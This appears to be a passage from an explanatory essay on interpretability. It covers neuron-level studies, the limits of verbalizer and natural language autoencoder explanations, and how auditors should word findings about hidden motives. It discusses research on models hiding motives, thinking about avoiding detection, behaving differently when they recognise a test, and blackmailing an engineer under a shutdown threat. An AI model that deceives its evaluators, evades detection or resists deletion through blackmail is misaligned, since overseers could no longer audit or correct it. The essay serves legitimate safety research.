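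Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research, and calls his essay a working hypothesis. He thinks most apparent mixtures come from neurons that extend what they detect during training. One began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to combine words beginning with "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they were "pr" words too.

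Reports of this change often set 1.7% of neurons beside 90%, but the studies counted different things:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | Neurons in GPT-2 XL that they could interpret, by their most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Neurons in GPT-2 XL with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Neurons in Qwen3-32B with one main job, taking positive and negative activations separately | About 90% |
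| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Occasions on which a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

The second row comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* and is the fairest comparison with the first because both use the same model. The last row comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study published by Anthropic. That row counts occasions, so a neuron can pass even if unrelated texts activate it at different times. One neuron in the study contributes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It mixes hacking with the Bible if you describe it by what activates it, but has a single function if you describe it by what it adds to the model's output.

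Researchers revised their earlier interpretations partly because they had missed facts. Describing a neuron as responding to "cats and cars" would not have led anyone to expect a response to foxes or flames, but "V shapes" does. The vocabulary also changed, since researchers have to decide whether a neuron for the same idiom in two languages has one job or two. Cammarata says that his percentages depend on such decisions, but that the decisions matter little. The networks changed too. Hardly any neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after some ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. This result doesn't correct earlier interpretations of the old network, which still has messy late layers when Cammarata retrains it.

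A critic may suspect that a clever observer can find a common theme in any mixture after the fact. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look like mixtures. The best answer is to test what the descriptions can predict. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A judge used these descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because even a vague description would exclude most random text. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Tigges and colleagues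 also say that some neurons do mix concepts.

Knowing what each neuron does would still leave a lot to explain, because motives depend on combinations of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Nanda jokes in the Hindustan Times report that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but, combined with one for socks, form part of a plan to take over the world.

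Some earlier results hardly depend on the old view of neurons. The model answered "Sacramento" when researchers swapped in "California", whether the swap is described in terms of features or neurons. As a pluralist would expect, the revision also doesn't provide one vocabulary for every task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose, but steered models about as well as trained methods did.

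Words for motives may also need revising. Cammarata, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything*, calls "deception" a useful initial frame, but expects the parts of a model that contribute to deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that matters for safety. An investigator who reports today that a deception feature was active may, like someone who reported a cat and car neuron in 2020, have observed something real but given it the wrong name.

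### Three conditions for a readable explanation

A verbalizer generates its own descriptions, so the risk of mislabeling is greater. Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions that its explanations should meet before they count as evidence of why a model acted.

They call the first condition *independence*. It requires a check that could refute the explanation and that the verbalizer could not have adapted to during training. Reconstruction fails this condition because the verbalizer was trained on it. Intervening on the model and watching its behaviour meets the condition. Šekrst and Geld suggest a routine that takes fairly little compute, which is to edit the claim about what a state does and mark the claim as unverified if the reconstructed activation doesn't change. If the activation does change, they suggest steering the model with the difference, as in the rabbit experiment.

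*Reference* requires the explanation to be about the state that caused it. Smoke is a reliable sign of fire because fire causes it, but a sentence about fire can have many causes and can be false. An activation helps cause the verbalizer's sentence, but so do the fixed prompt, the summaries the verbalizer learned from, and the penalty on changing its style. Šekrst and Geld want reports to use separate fields for the words that identify an activation and any claim about its role or purpose, so that readers can see which part the reconstruction score supports.

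Under the third condition, *stakes*, the standard rises with the harm that acting on an error could cause. Someone looking for ideas may need only a known error rate and clearly separated fields. In an audit, a claim about a state's role should pass an intervention test before it enters the record.

Šekrst and Geld are pessimistic about meeting these conditions when there is no known answer to check against, as with a hidden aim in a released model, because developers want verbalizers for such cases. Independence seems more achievable than they suggest, because a researcher can refute a claim about a model's belief without knowing what the model believes. If an explanation attributes a model's restraint to suspicion that it is being tested, but removing the supposed suspicion doesn't change the model's behavior over hundreds of reruns, there is good reason to doubt the explanation. A change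 in behavior would be weaker evidence for the explanation, since rival explanations might also account for it.

Separating the fields is only a rule of presentation, and even that takes judgement, because "the model thinks the scenario is constructed" both identifies an activation and describes what it does. Finding out what the state is about is harder, because the researcher needs situations that distinguish the candidate interpretations. She can build some for suspicion of a test, such as a clumsy prompt from a real customer, but she may have no way to stage a convincing opportunity for an aim that the model would pursue only after gaining real power.

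The stakes condition requires an error rate that nobody can measure directly. Šekrst and Geld propose using the rate of invented claims about the text as a lower bound on the rate of false claims about the model's processing. This is a sensible starting assumption but not a true bound, because claims about processing are harder to check but not necessarily false more often. Researchers can measure the error rate for planted motives using model organisms, although planted motives may be easier to find than others.

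### "Claude's thoughts"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present natural language autoencoders (NLAs) as a source of hypotheses that researchers should check by other methods. Anthropic announced the same work with the phrase "turning Claude's thoughts into text". In the announcement, Anthropic says that activations encode Claude's thoughts and that this method, unlike earlier tools, "does speak for itself". It also says that the explanations can be wrong, that errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the text, and that it looks for themes and tries to corroborate them. The page includes most of the paper's main warnings, but people who see only the headline will miss them. Šekrst and Geld cite news reports that repeated the language about thoughts.

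The difference also affects how people read the numbers. According to the announcement, NLAs indicate that Claude is aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using such rates only for comparisons.

Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read about an AI's "true thoughts" will treat an explanation as testimony and the absence of one as exoneration. The announcement says that NLAs "revealed" that one model was thinking about how to avoid detection, but a second model wrote that description from a list of numbers. A regulator who mistook such a hypothesis for a confession might punish a developer, or demand a costly fix, for a motive the model never had.

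The second mistake could be worse, because a clean report gives no one a reason to look again. An auditing agent with an NLA found the planted motive in at most 15% of its attempts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one model in ten has a hidden motive, that an audit finds it 15% of the time, and that the audit wrongly reports one in 5% of innocent models. Then

chance of a hidden motive after a positive report = 0.10 × 0.15 ÷ (0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 25%

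chance of a hidden motive after a clean report = 0.10 × 0.85 ÷ (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9%

The positive report is a good reason to investigate, even though three out of four such reports would be false. The clean report barely changes what we should believe.

Clean reports are even less informative when a transcript is too long to read in full. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run one on every token of a long transcript. If a revealing passage takes up 20 tokens out of 5,000 and an auditor runs the NLA on 50 chosen at random, she will miss the passage about 82% of the time. She should therefore report how many tokens she checked, at which layers, and how often the same procedure finds a deliberately planted motive.

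### One finding in three wordings

In the blackmail test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and an NLA described the scenario as feeling constructed. An auditor could report this at three strengths:

| Strength | What the report would say | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| State found | "The model was in a state that is more common in tests than in ordinary use." | The state recurs across differently worded tests and is rare in ordinary conversations. A second method also detects it. |
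| Role tested | "This state made the model less likely to blackmail the engineer." | Suppressing the state just before the decision makes blackmail more common over many reruns. Equally large changes to unrelated states do not. |
| Motive inferred | "The model held back in order to pass the test." | The model's conduct follows whatever it believes will pass, including when that changes, and other motives predict its conduct less well. |

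The published comparisons between tests and ordinary use support the first wording, as do the results from steering and from more realistic prompts. Even with that wording, the auditor should avoid calling the state "suspicion", since it might track only how artificial a prompt looks.

An experiment that established the second wording would leave the third open. A model that thinks a scenario is invented may see no real shutdown to prevent, and so have nothing to gain from blackmail, whether or not it cares about passing. To separate these motives, a researcher could try to make the model believe the threat is real by telling it that examiners are watching and will delete it afterwards whatever it does, unless the engineer intervenes. A model that was holding back to pass should still hold back, while one that had only thought nothing was at stake would now have a reason to blackmail the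 engineer.
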